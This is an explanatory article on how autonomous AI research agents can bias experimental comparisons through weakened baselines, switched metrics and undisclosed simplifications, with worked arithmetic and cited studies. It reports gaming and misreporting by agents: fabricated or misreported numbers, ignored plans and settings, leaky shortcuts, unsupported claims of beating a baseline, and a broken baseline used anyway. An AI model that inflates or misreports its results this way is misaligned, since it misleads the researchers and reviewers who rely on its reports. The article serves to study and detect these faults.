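# Weakened baselines, switched metrics and undisclosed simplifications in research run by AI agents

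## What is a fair comparison, and how can an agent bias it?

A research agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict and generate text) combined with tools and a control program. It plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper, with little or no human help. Most such agents work in machine learning, where a typical paper argues that a new technique does better than an existing one. An agent can make the new technique look better than it is without inventing any numbers. It can tune the existing technique too little (a weakened baseline), report a different measure of success from the one it was set (metric switching), or shrink the data or the problem without saying so (undisclosed simplification).

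### A small experiment

Suppose a shopping site's staff have labelled 10,000 customer reviews as genuine or fake. A researcher suspects that a program will catch more fakes if it uses the hour of posting as well as the words. The program that uses both is the *proposed method*, the technique the paper will argue for. An ordinary text classifier that uses only the words is the *baseline*, the existing method the researcher compares it against. Without a baseline, nobody could tell how much of a 92% score came from using the hour of posting.

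The researcher splits the reviews into three parts. Both programs learn from 7,000 of them, the *training data*. The researcher uses another 1,000, the *validation data*, to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings fixed before training that affect how well a method does. A common example is the learning rate, which controls how strongly a program adjusts itself after each error. The researcher tries twenty settings for each program and keeps whichever does best on the validation data, so both programs get the same *tuning budget*. The researcher uses the last 2,000 reviews, the *test set*, only for the final score, because a program chosen for its score on particular reviews will tend to score higher on those reviews than on new ones.

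Before running anything, the researcher also fixes the *metric*, the formula that turns a program's answers into a score. Accuracy, the share of reviews labelled correctly, is one metric. F1 is another, and combines the share of flagged reviews that really are fake with the share of fakes that the program catches. A choice made in advance cannot depend on which formula happens to flatter the new program. The outcome of the experiment is then a subtraction:

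gain = M(P, T) − M(B, T)

Here P is the tuned proposed method, B the tuned baseline, T the test set and M the metric. If P scores 92.5 and B scores 91.0, the gain is 1.5 points. Training involves chance, so a careful researcher repeats the runs with several *random seeds* (the numbers that start the random-number generator) and reports the average and spread of the scores.

Each move alters a different part of the subtraction. A weakened baseline lowers M(B, T) because the agent never gave B decent settings. Metric switching replaces M. Undisclosed simplification replaces T, or the training data and the problem behind both scores. In every case the arithmetic is still correct, but the gain no longer measures what the reader thinks it does.

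In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents explicit requirements for a fair comparison. The agents were told to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and to give each the same computing and tuning. They were also told to report all the standard metrics, not only the one on which the method wins, and to use the test set only once, for the final evaluation. An agent that breaks these rules may therefore have been given them explicitly.

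### How an agent runs the experiment

An agent with the same task goes through roughly the same steps as a person: it forms or receives an idea, writes a plan, writes code, runs it, chooses which results to keep and writes the paper. The agent can weaken a baseline in the plan, by picking an old or weak competitor, or in the code, by leaving the baseline at default settings while trying twenty settings for its own method. It can simplify the experiment in the code or during the runs. For example, it may load 500 reviews instead of 7,000 so that a trial finishes sooner, and then never restore the full set. It can switch metrics when it writes the scoring code, or later, when the results are in and it decides what goes into the table. Whether readers learn of any of this depends on what the agent writes in the paper.

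*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as any system in which a language model, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. The systems relevant here cover nearly all the stages. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports controlled tests of two of the most prominent open-source ones, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The two systems' designs differ in ways that affect where a comparison can go wrong.

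In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents carry out a research idea supplied by a human. A "PhD" agent and a "postdoc" agent agree on a plan that names the models, the datasets and the main steps. An "ML engineer" agent writes the code that prepares the data. A module called mle-solver then writes the experiment code and makes up to three attempts to repair it if it fails. Another language model, the reward model, uses the plan, the code and the output to score from 0 to 1 how closely the program carries out the plan. The solver keeps a pool of the highest-scoring programs and continues to edit them. In principle, this scoring discourages departures from the plan, but only those the reward model detects, and it helps keep a comparison fair only if the plan was fair. A second module drafts and revises the report. People can give feedback at each stage,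 but *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later study that builds on the system, ran it without any human intervention.

The AI Scientist v2 also generates the research idea. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) divide its experiments into four stages. The system first gets a simple prototype to run, then tunes its hyperparameters until training stabilises and the code runs on at least two datasets. The tuned prototype is the baseline. In the third stage the system implements the research idea on top of this baseline, and in the fourth it runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to measure what it contributes. Within each stage the system grows a tree of program variants, and a language model picks the one to carry forward based on scores, training behaviour and plot quality.

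The third stage ends only when its computing budget runs out. The proposed method may therefore go through many rounds of improvement after work on the baseline has stopped, and the published schedule has no step that sends the agent back to give the baseline as many rounds. This makes a weak baseline possible, but it does not show that any particular paper from the system has one. In the writing step, a model drafts the paper from the original idea, summaries of the experiments, the plotting script and descriptions of the figures. If a summary omits that a run used only part of the data, the draft can easily omit it too.

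A newer practice drops most of this machinery and gives the whole job to a general coding agent, a commercial or open tool in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code a topic in computer science and a short guideline for each stage, and left the idea, the plan and the experiments to the agent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents more guidance. Each agent received a published or recent scientific paper with its code and data, a follow-up direction from one of the paper's authors, and a specification of what it had to hold fixed, what it could vary and what would count as success. They set no time limit and relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete.

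### What counts as one of the three moves

Agents make many kinds of mistake, and a definition has to pick out those that bias a comparison. A weakened baseline, a switched metric or a simplification belongs to the subject of this article's title when three conditions hold together:

1. The protocol departs from the one assigned or, where nobody assigned one, from a fair comparison.
2. The departure favours the paper's claim.
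3. The paper does not disclose the departure.

The first condition includes two standards because agents work under two kinds of instruction. Lee and colleagues tell the agent which parts of the setting to hold fixed, so a reader can check any departure against the specification. Zhang and colleagues' agents write their own plans, so a judge has to rely on the general rules of fair comparison and on what the agent proposed to do.

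A departure favours the claim most plainly when it raises the proposed method's score, but it can also do so by making the evidence look broader than it is. If the paper describes training on 7,000 reviews and the code used 500, the claim seems better supported than it is, even if the score went down. Disclosure must appear in the paper, where a reader of the result will see it. A comment in the code is not enough, nor is a line in the *trace log*, the record of the agent's plans, commands, outputs and failed runs.

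The definition does not depend on intent. A baseline left at default settings misleads the reader equally whether the agent wanted a larger gain or just never tuned it.

Human researchers biased comparisons before AI agents did. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) catalogue 44 practices that can inflate a reported result. They distinguish *nerfing*, which means weakening the baselines, from *hacking*, which means choosing experimental settings after seeing the results and reporting the favourable ones. "Baseline nerfing" is tuning the competitor less, while "baseline hacking" is seeking out a weak competitor. "Subset hacking" is redrawing part of a benchmark (a shared dataset with a scoring rule) until one's own method wins, and "metric hacking" is picking the metric afterwards. They judge that baseline nerfing can plausibly happen by accident,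 but that baseline hacking and subset hacking cannot. Among their examples is a finding that 79% of papers claiming machine learning beats standard numerical solvers for partial differential equations had compared it with a weak baseline. They do not estimate how common the practices are overall. They also grant that their remedy, tuning the baseline and the new method a "similar amount", is hard to apply, because twenty attempts may be plenty for a method with one hyperparameter and far too few for a method with six.

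Simplifying an experiment is ordinary research practice as long as the paper discloses it. One example is the first paper from The AI Scientist v2 to pass peer review at a workshop. Its plan called for two established tests of whether networks can recombine familiar parts (SCAN and COGS), plus machine translation and a task that turns questions into formal queries. The finished paper used synthetic arithmetic expressions instead, a much narrower test. But readers can see how narrow it was, because the abstract names the arithmetic data and reports that the proposed technique brought no significant improvement. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Codex often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. They faulted those papers for thin evidence, which is a different problem from misdescribing the evidence.

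Lee and colleagues describe a borderline case. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but lost when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its sample-efficiency target and did worse on all three materials meant to test transfer. The agent stopped improving the method and wrote the paper around these outcomes, including the shortfalls, so it failed the assignment but deceived nobody. If it had reported only the favourable split, the same experiments would have met all three conditions.

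Lee and colleagues use the term "self-directed scope reduction" for cases where an agent, without authorisation, replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal. The term covers more than undisclosed simplification, because an agent can make an unauthorised cut and still report it. Lee and colleagues also say that such changes can be reasonable in research.

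### Invented numbers, leaked test data and lucky runs

Three other faults often appear in the same papers. *Fabrication* means reporting a number that no experiment produced, such as a score for a baseline that the agent never ran. Rerunning the code is a rough way to tell fabrication from an undertuned baseline, because it will reproduce the undertuned baseline's low score but not an invented one.

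Audit categories do not always follow this distinction. Zhang and colleagues count a paper under "fabricated results" if its numbers disagree with the output files, if it describes components missing from the code, or if its stated hyperparameters differ from those in the configuration. Some of these papers may report real scores from an easier experiment than the one they describe, which is undisclosed simplification. Lee and colleagues have separate categories for hard-coded results, misreported baseline results and use of held-out data during development. None of these clearly covers an undertuned baseline whose score is reported correctly.

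*Leakage* means that information from the test set gets into training or tuning. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code behind the workshop paper, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. Such overlap makes scores unreliable. Unlike a weakened baseline, which always favors the proposed method, it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, because it can raise the baseline's score too.

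*Run selection* means repeating one protocol many times and reporting the best result. Leech and colleagues cite a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, that came from keeping the best of 10,000 random seeds. Run selection can bias a comparison without any change to the data, metric or baseline. It can also be disclosed. Yamada and colleagues ran each of their ideas several times, submitted the best manuscript for each idea, and described the procedure in their report.

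Some cases fit more than one category. An agent that keeps drawing new subsets of the reviews until its method wins has both simplified the task and selected a lucky run. An agent that reports the best of ten seeds for its own method but a single seed for the baseline has selected a run and given the baseline a tenth as many chances.

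## How does a weakened baseline create a false gain?

A paper's gain is the proposed method's score minus the baseline's, so a weakened baseline makes the gain larger. An agent can weaken a baseline through several ordinary shortcuts.

### Ways to weaken a baseline

The easiest shortcut is to run the baseline at its default settings. How much this lowers the baseline's score varies a great deal between datasets. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) compared one fixed default configuration with searches through 40 configurations on eight tabular datasets. On seven of them, the default scored within about a percentage point of the configurations the searches chose, as measured on the test set. On the eighth, a four-class problem named vehicle, the default scored 73.5% and the configuration chosen by a random search scored 82.4%. A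 researcher who tuned only the proposed method would gain about nine points on vehicle and almost nothing elsewhere. Averaged over all eight datasets, that would look like a modest, general gain of about one point.

Giving the baseline fewer trials is a milder version of the same shortcut. If an agent tries three settings for the baseline and thirty for its own method, it can truthfully write that it tuned both. Rodrigues and colleagues criticize the literature they set out to check for doing this, with three trials in place of a properly tuned search.

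Shorter training has a similar effect. A neural network usually improves over many passes through its training data, so a baseline that the agent stops early scores lower than it would have with more training. Giving both methods equal training time does not fully solve the problem, because a method that learns quickly and then levels off will look better at an early cut-off than one that learns slowly and ends higher.

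A faulty reimplementation can lower a baseline's score far more than any of these. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found an example in code that Petkar and colleagues had released. The dataset, Cora, consists of scientific papers linked by citations, and a program has to name each paper's topic. The code took the papers' texts from one file and their topics from another, but the two files list the papers in different orders, so only 18.4% of the texts were paired with the right topic. Petkar and colleagues had reported scores of about 29% for models that used only the text, and concluded that the citation links alone were enough for the task. Podstawski rebuilt the loading step and trained a simple text classifier, which scored 29.1% with the mismatched files and 80.9% with the correct ones. Podstawski could not establish that the released code had produced the published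 result, but the experiment shows that one indexing error can lower a baseline's score by more than 50 percentage points.

Sometimes a suspiciously low score is the only sign that something is wrong. Podstawski points to a paper on the UniGraph system, in which a standard graph neural network (a network that passes information along links) scores 48.42% on Cora with 20 labelled papers per topic. The same kind of network reached 81.5% in 2017 with the same number of labels. The two experiments represent the text differently and may differ in other ways, which could explain part of the 33-point gap.

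An agent can also run its baseline correctly but choose a poor one, such as an old method that newer ones have overtaken. Or it can copy the baseline's score from another paper instead of running it. Copying is harmless if the data split, inputs and tuning all match, but they often don't. Podstawski found that all 32 baseline scores in one part of a table in a 2026 paper on a method named KCoT were identical to those in an earlier paper, and found no statement that they were taken from there. The KCoT paper also reports a score of 94.23% for the method GraphGPT on a set of medical papers, while another paper reports 81.76% on the same split. Podstawski does not take this as evidence that GraphGPT is unstable, since the two configurations may differ. But an author who wanted a weak baseline could cite the lower score and add about 12.5 points to the apparent gain.

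### How much unequal tuning is worth

For unequal tuning, simple arithmetic gives the size of the false gain. Suppose an agent picks settings at random, and the scores they produce follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and spread s, where the spread is the standard deviation. Each score can then be written as m + s × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. Multiplying by s and adding m does not change which of several draws is the largest. The expected best of n scores is therefore

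E[best of n] = m + s × c(n)

where c(n) is the average value of the largest of n standard normal draws. To find it, let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw falls below z. The chance that all n draws fall below z is Φ(z) multiplied by itself n times, and the average of the largest draw follows from that:

c(n) = ∫ z × n × Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ × φ(z) dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at z. Numerical integration gives the factors below. The last column applies them to a method with m = 80 and s = 1.5.

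| Settings tried (n) | Factor c(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 83.8 |

Suppose two methods are equally good, both with m = 80 and s = 1.5. If the agent tries twenty settings for its own method and one for the baseline, the expected gain is 1.5 × 1.87, or about 2.8 points. If it tries twenty for each, the expected gain is zero. With the unequal tuning, a proposed method that was two points worse than the baseline would still score about 0.8 points higher on average.

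The first few trials matter most, so even a brief search for the baseline removes much of the false gain. Trying five settings for the baseline instead of one would cut the false gain from 2.8 points to about 1.1, while raising the budget for the agent's own method from twenty settings to a hundred would add only about one point.

When the two methods are equally good, the method with more trials also wins about 95% of the time. Each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, and 20 of them come from that method. This holds for any distribution without ties, not just the bell curve, as long as both methods share it and the draws are independent.

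#### Why a clean test set does not help

The test set does not expose such a gain. In the example of the fake reviews, the test reviews protect against a program that did well on the validation reviews by luck, but a program with a well-chosen learning rate really does label new reviews better than it would with a random one. Its test score and the baseline's are both correct for the settings used. The error is crediting the gain to the hour of posting when it came from the search for settings.

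Real validation scores reflect both luck and better settings, and the test set removes only the luck. Suppose luck adds an independent spread of 1.0 to the validation scores, on top of the real spread of 1.5. The combined spread is √(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.8, so the best of twenty validation scores will be about 3.4 points above the mean. Only 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.0²) of that advantage, or 69%, comes from better settings, so the gain shrinks to about 2.3 points on the test set. Repeating the runs with more random seeds doesn't remove this remaining gain. It makes both averages more precise, so the false gain becomes easier to call statistically significant.

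In one comparison, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a tuned system against a default one at several tuning budgets and checks whether each way of reporting the scores gets the sign of the gap right. The default's score stays fixed while the tuned system's budget changes. This design is sensible for testing whether tuning helps. But even a perfect estimate of the gap would not be a fair test of whether one method is better than another, because only one system was tuned.

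#### Where the formula goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the agent draws settings independently and at random, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the two methods have the same mean and spread. None of these assumptions holds exactly. An agent that learns from earlier trials may improve faster than the formula predicts, or it may get stuck near its first guess. A method whose only hyperparameter works well across a wide range of values has a small spread and loses little when it isn't tuned.

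The bell curve also overestimates the gains from large budgets, because accuracy cannot rise above 100% and usually levels off well before that. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the best random search score, averaged over their eight datasets, was 83.7% after one trial, 87.1% after three, 88.2% after five, 89.2% after twelve and 90.0% after forty. The rise over the first three trials implies a spread of about 4 points. With that spread, the formula predicts 92.4% after forty trials, but the real curve flattened sooner. These are also cross-validation scores, which come from the data used to choose the settings, so part of the rise is luck. On the test set, as noted above, only the vehicle dataset showed a large difference.

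Defaults are also usually better than random draws, because people choose settings that work. The fixed default in the same study scored 88.7%, between random search's results at five and twelve trials. Leaving a baseline at a sensible default may therefore lower its score much less than giving it a single random trial, so the 2.8 points in the example should not be taken as the typical loss from leaving a baseline untuned.

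### Two studies of methods that people designed

Rodrigues and colleagues also asked whether a language model can give good advice on hyperparameters. The model takes a description of the dataset and the scores so far, and proposes the next configuration. Earlier papers had claimed that language models used this way find strong configurations within very few tries, because they have already learned what tends to work. Here the language model is the proposed method, and the baselines are classical search procedures, including random search.

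The adviser's first score, which appeared to support the claim, came from a fixed default configuration rather than from the language model. After one evaluation the adviser had reached 88.7%, against 83.7% for random search and about 86.5% for two more sophisticated optimisers. The program scored the default before it sent the model any prompt, so runs with seven different language models had the same first score to within 0.01 points. The classical searches had started without that default.

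Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default configuration the adviser had started from. The adviser's lead fell to 0.20 points after two evaluations and was gone after five. After twelve, the adviser was 0.37 points behind. On the test set, the configurations it finally chose did no better than that default (a difference of −0.01 points).

Both sides had the same number of evaluations at every point in the comparison, so counting trials would not have revealed the problem. The baselines were weak because they lacked a good starting point, which is itself the product of earlier tuning. The control is convincing for random search, whose later draws do not depend on where it starts, but it is only approximate for the other optimisers, as Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge. The result also covers only tabular data, and one finding partly counts against it. The main adviser,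 which used Claude Haiku, stayed near the default on the vehicle dataset, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82% there, about as high as random search.

Podstawski examines more published claims but explains less about their causes. The task is to label each text in a linked collection, such as papers that cite each other. Many recent papers report that methods built on large language models do best at this. Podstawski took the data splits from three such studies, which gave 24 combinations of dataset and protocol, and ran four baselines that need little compute on them. Each baseline got 50 tuning trials, and Podstawski chose among them using only validation data. One baseline, Correct & Smooth, makes a first guess from the words in each text and then adjusts it using the known labels of linked texts.

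Correct & Smooth trailed the best reported language-model result by a median of 2.3 points. On 15 of the 24 tasks it came within three points or did better, and on a dataset of Amazon products it won by 3.5 points. That is a narrow margin for methods that need far more compute. Many of the gains nevertheless survived. Of the 22 tasks on which Podstawski could run a significance test, the language-model method was significantly better on 12 and significantly worse on one. On the Reddit dataset it led by more than ten points in both settings. The comparison also put the low-compute baselines at somewhat of a disadvantage, since each was compared with the best of several language-model methods, picked by test score.

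Podstawski's study shows that a reader who sees only weak competitors in a table can badly overestimate how much an expensive method adds. Podstawski did not rerun the language-model methods and does not claim that undertuned baselines produced the narrow margins. Rodrigues and colleagues have stronger evidence on cause, because the gain disappeared when they gave the baseline the advantage it had lacked.

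### Baselines in research run by agents

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent whose workflow makes unequal tuning easy to see. The agent starts from one published paper and its code, proposes an improvement to the paper's method, implements it, and keeps revising the implementation until it beats the original method, which is the baseline. Miyai and colleagues applied the agent to three papers, two on recognising images that belong to none of the known classes and one on detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

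The revision stage allows up to 50 iterations and ends when a working version of the new method scores higher than the baseline. At every stage, the instructions tell the coding agent not to modify the baseline code "because it works fine", and the only option they describe for running it is the name of the results folder. The published workflow therefore gives the agent no way to retune the baseline and no step for doing so. A later stage tests different hyperparameters, but only for the new method.

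Freezing the baseline helps because the agent cannot break code that it may not edit, and the original authors have presumably tuned their method already. The new method then has to beat something much better than a single random draw. But with up to 50 attempts, it could still do so by luck. Suppose a new idea is worthless, and each version of it has a 5% chance of edging past the baseline. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This is only a rough guide, because the real attempts build on one another. Still, "the method beat the baseline" is weak evidence when beating the baseline was the condition for stopping. Miyai and colleagues concede that some of the successful solutions may have worked only by chance, and might not carry over to other datasets.

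One of the generated papers has an example of one-sided tuning. It extends Min-K%++, a method that scores a text by averaging over the k% of its word fragments that score lowest. The new method also uses k. The agent tried several values of k for it, recommended 60%, and wrote that the new method beat the baseline across the whole range. In a comment on the paper, Miyai and colleagues point out that it contains no results for Min-K%++ at different values of k, so the claim has no support. The reported gains are only 0.6 to 1.6 points of AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. A better k for the baseline might have closed part of that gap, or it might have changed nothing.

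The risk report in the same work has one entry on experiments, which covers false gains from incorrect code in the proposed method. The report does not discuss unequal tuning. In the experiments on unfamiliar images, the agent often rescaled the scores within each batch of images processed together. By convention in that field, a batch contains only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones, so rescaling by batch leaks information about which group an image belongs to. Miyai and colleagues say that the agent often arrived at such invalid solutions during its many attempts to improve performance.

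A bug can inflate the proposed method's score without changing the baseline's, and this is more likely to affect the comparison when the method is revised more than the baseline. Each revision can introduce a bug, and a system that keeps the highest-scoring version will keep the bugs that raise the score, while a baseline that is never revised can't gain in this way.

Reviewers of papers from an earlier version of the system also objected that the papers compared the new method with only one competitor. Miyai and colleagues accepted the criticism but replied that autonomous systems could not yet choose further competitors and reproduce them accurately without human help.

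An agent that has to build the baseline itself may not use the planned settings. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. One set of agents wrote the plans, and Claude Code ran the experiments. The plans specified the baseline settings, but during long sessions Claude Code often set its own hyperparameters instead of consulting the plans. Trehan and Chopra found it hard to tell which conditions a given experiment had used. They added a configuration file and reminded the agent in every task to use it, which helped, but the agent still sometimes ignored its instructions.

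Trehan and Chopra do not report how often this happened or whether the substituted settings were worse than the planned ones. Their finding shows a departure from the protocol, but not that the departure favoured the proposed method. Unplanned settings could even raise a baseline's score.

In one clear case of a weak baseline, an agent was testing an idea for improving Dreamer, a program that learns to act by predicting the consequences of its actions. The agent needed ordinary Dreamer for comparison, so it rewrote the original in a different programming library. The rewritten version received zeros instead of the rewards it was supposed to learn from. The agent had also planned to train it on a fixed set of recorded data, although Dreamer has to gather new experience as it learns. The chosen task required continuous control, which that version of the baseline did not support. The resulting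 baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agent still used it for the comparison.

Almost any method that learned at all would have beaten this baseline. No false gain followed here. Another bug had cut off the training signal that the new method depended on, so both sides of the comparison were broken. A separate evaluation agent noticed the baseline's poor performance and judged the experiment invalid, and the attempt ended there. The case shows that an agent can build a nearly useless baseline and carry on, and that a fairly simple check against known scores can catch the problem.

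The one attempt that produced an accepted paper reported a failure rather than a gain. The agents had proposed a new way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The detector performed worse than simpler baselines, and the system rewrote the project as a study of why. This reverses the bias from unequal tuning, because a badly tuned detector would make the reported failure look worse. The paper did disclose that the detector was extremely sensitive to its settings.

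Trehan and Chopra's study cannot show how common weak baselines are in agents' work, because it covers only four attempts and has no systematic counts. A brief search found no audit that counts how many settings an agent tried for each method. The closest figure is from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, which records misreported baseline results in 15 of the 135 submissions that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) counts there. That category may not include an undertuned baseline whose score was reported accurately. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* identifies a blind spot in comparisons with outside baselines that ran on a different, usually unstated budget, but by budget it means the cost of running the models, not the number of settings tried. It cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi which found that well-known papers on agent benchmarks disclosed essentially nothing about even that cost.

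## How does switching the metric change the verdict?

Switching the metric can make even a well-tuned baseline lose to a method that does the assigned task worse. The test set and the two programs' answers stay the same, but the agent scores those answers with a different formula.

### One set of answers, two winners

Suppose the shopping site tests both programs on 1,000 reviews, of which 50 are fake. The baseline flags 100 reviews and catches 40 of the fakes. The new method flags only 15 reviews and catches 10 of the fakes. The last row of the table is for a program that never flags anything.

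| | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | False alarms | Genuine reviews passed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 10 | 60 | 890 | 93.0% | 0.53 |
| New method | 10 | 40 | 5 | 945 | 95.5% | 0.31 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged reviews that are fake) and recall (the share of fakes caught). In terms of the counts in the table,

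F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

F1 does not count the genuine reviews that a program correctly passes, but these make up nearly all of the accuracy score. The new method has better precision (67% against 40%) but far worse recall (20% against 80%), so its F1 score is clearly lower. If the assignment specified F1, an agent could still put accuracy in the results table and truthfully report a gain of 2.5 points. The program that flags nothing would also beat the baseline on accuracy, by two points.

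Accuracy can be a reasonable metric here, because it counts a missed fake and a false alarm equally, and some shops might want that. If a missed fake instead does w times as much harm as a false alarm, the baseline's total harm is 60 + 10w and the new method's is 5 + 40w. The two are equal when w is about 1.8. The baseline is better when w is higher than that, and the new method is better when it is lower. The choice of program therefore depends on how much worse the shop considers a missed fake to be, and an agent that picks the metric after seeing the scores makes that judgement for the shop.

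The new method may be no better at telling fake reviews from real ones. Most classifiers give each review a score and flag those above a threshold, so simply raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed fakes. To find out whether the hour of posting helped, the researcher would have to compare the programs when they flag the same number of reviews, or use a measure such as AUROC that does not depend on the threshold.

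An agent may also report another metric's number under the assigned metric's name, for example by giving 95.5% as the F1 score when that figure belongs to a different metric. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) groups this error with numbers taken from the wrong experiment or run. Its human annotators checked 256 numerical claims in 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported claims matched a value somewhere in the agent's files, but not the value from the right source. Mislabeling a number misreports the assigned metric rather than changing it, but may mislead the reader in the same direction.

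### The odds of winning on something

The two programs in the table really do behave differently. Switching metrics can also produce a winner when two methods are equally good and only luck separates their scores. On any one metric, the new method then comes out ahead half the time, ignoring ties. If an agent computes k metrics and their results are independent, the chance that the new method loses on every one is ½ multiplied by itself k times, so

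P(wins on at least one) = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

If a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, it has a 50% chance of scoring higher on any one metric by luck. Its chance of scoring higher on at least one of several independent metrics is 75% for two, 87.5% for three and about 97% for five. A larger test set makes the lucky margins smaller but doesn't change these odds. Requiring statistical significance helps more. If the method has a 5% chance of a significant win by luck on each metric, its chance of at least one such win among five independent metrics is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A reader who sees only one metric in the paper would assume the chance was 5%.

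Real metrics are rarely independent, because the researcher computes them from the same answers. A program that happens to label a few more reviews correctly will usually gain on accuracy and on F1 together. Correlation of this kind lowers the odds. For two metrics whose score differences follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the chance of winning on at least one is

3/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

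If two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, a method that is no better than the baseline has about a 60% chance of beating it on at least one of them, compared with 75% if the metrics were independent. With three metrics that all correlate at 0.8 with one another, the chance is about 65% instead of 87.5%. With perfect correlation, extra metrics make no difference and the chance is 50%.

Some metrics tend to move in opposite directions, though, which makes a method more likely to win on at least one of them than if they were independent. If two programs differ only in how readily they flag a review, the stricter one will usually win on precision and the more lenient one on recall. At ρ = −1, the formula gives 100%, so each method is sure to win on something. The freedom an agent gains from a list of metrics therefore depends less on the list's length than on how differently the metrics can rank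 the methods.

### A controlled test of metric choice

These calculations show what an agent could do with several metrics. Luo and colleagues tested what Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 did when two metrics disagreed.

The task was invented so that no language model could have been trained on it. Each item is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the sequence is accepted. The rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red", "an even number of squares" or "the first triangle comes before the first diamond". The agent has to build a program that learns from labelled examples to predict whether a sequence is accepted.

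The metrics were new as well. With familiar ones, such as squared and absolute error, an agent may have a good reason to prefer one for the task at hand, and an observer could not tell a principled choice from an opportunistic one. Luo and colleagues therefore defined two versions of accuracy that mirror each other. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each sequence a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, from one to four:

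shape-weighted accuracy = Σ (shapes in sequence i × correct on i) / Σ (shapes in sequence i)

Here "correct on i" is 1 if the program labels sequence i correctly and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy uses the same formula with colours in place of shapes. Nothing in the task makes either one a better measure.

To make the metrics disagree, they corrupted some of the test labels but kept the training labels correct. In one condition they reversed the labels of 30% of the test sequences that contained all four shapes. A program that has learned the true rule then appears wrong on many of the sequences with the highest shape weights, which lowers its shape-weighted accuracy more than its colour-weighted accuracy. In the other condition they did the same to sequences with all four colours.

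A simple classifier the researchers built as a check scored about 95% on both metrics with clean labels. With shape noise, it scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric. With colour noise, it scored 66.6% on the shape metric and 61.6% on the colour metric. The researchers also gave the agents a best previous result to beat, which they set at roughly 70%. With shape noise, the choice of metric could therefore decide whether a paper reported beating that result or falling short of it.

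The instructions named both metrics and asked for the final test performance on "the provided metrics". Because the order of the names might matter, the instructions put the shape metric first in half the runs and the colour metric first in the other half. Each system ran 40 times, ten for each combination of the two orders and two kinds of noise. The table gives the number of runs out of ten, and the last column is calculated from the percentages Luo and colleagues report.

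| System | Named first | Metric the noise lowers more | Shape metric only | Both metrics | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 0 | 4 | 6 |
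| AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 7 | 3 |

When the shape metric was named first, Agent Laboratory used only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour metric would have looked better. Luo and colleagues found in the logs that it settled on the metric while writing the plan, before it had any results. When the colour metric was named first, the system usually reported both metrics and never reported the colour metric alone. The order clearly mattered, but the system was not simply choosing whichever metric came first.

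The AI Scientist v2 most often reported both metrics, as instructed, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used others, such as F1, training loss or measures it had devised itself. The wording of the instructions may have led to this, since they called for metrics "like" the two named ones. But they also called for a comparison with the earlier result on the provided metrics, which is impossible with F1 alone. Training loss is worse still, because it measures the program's errors on the data it learned from and so shows little about performance on new sequences. It also avoids the noisy test labels, since the training labels were correct.

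#### Did the agents choose the flattering metric?

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, and the counts support this finding. Across both systems, 25 runs reported only one of the two assigned metrics. Of these, 13 reported the metric that the noise had left higher and 12 reported the lower one. Under shape noise, the agents had 40 chances to look better by reporting only the colour metric, and they never did so.

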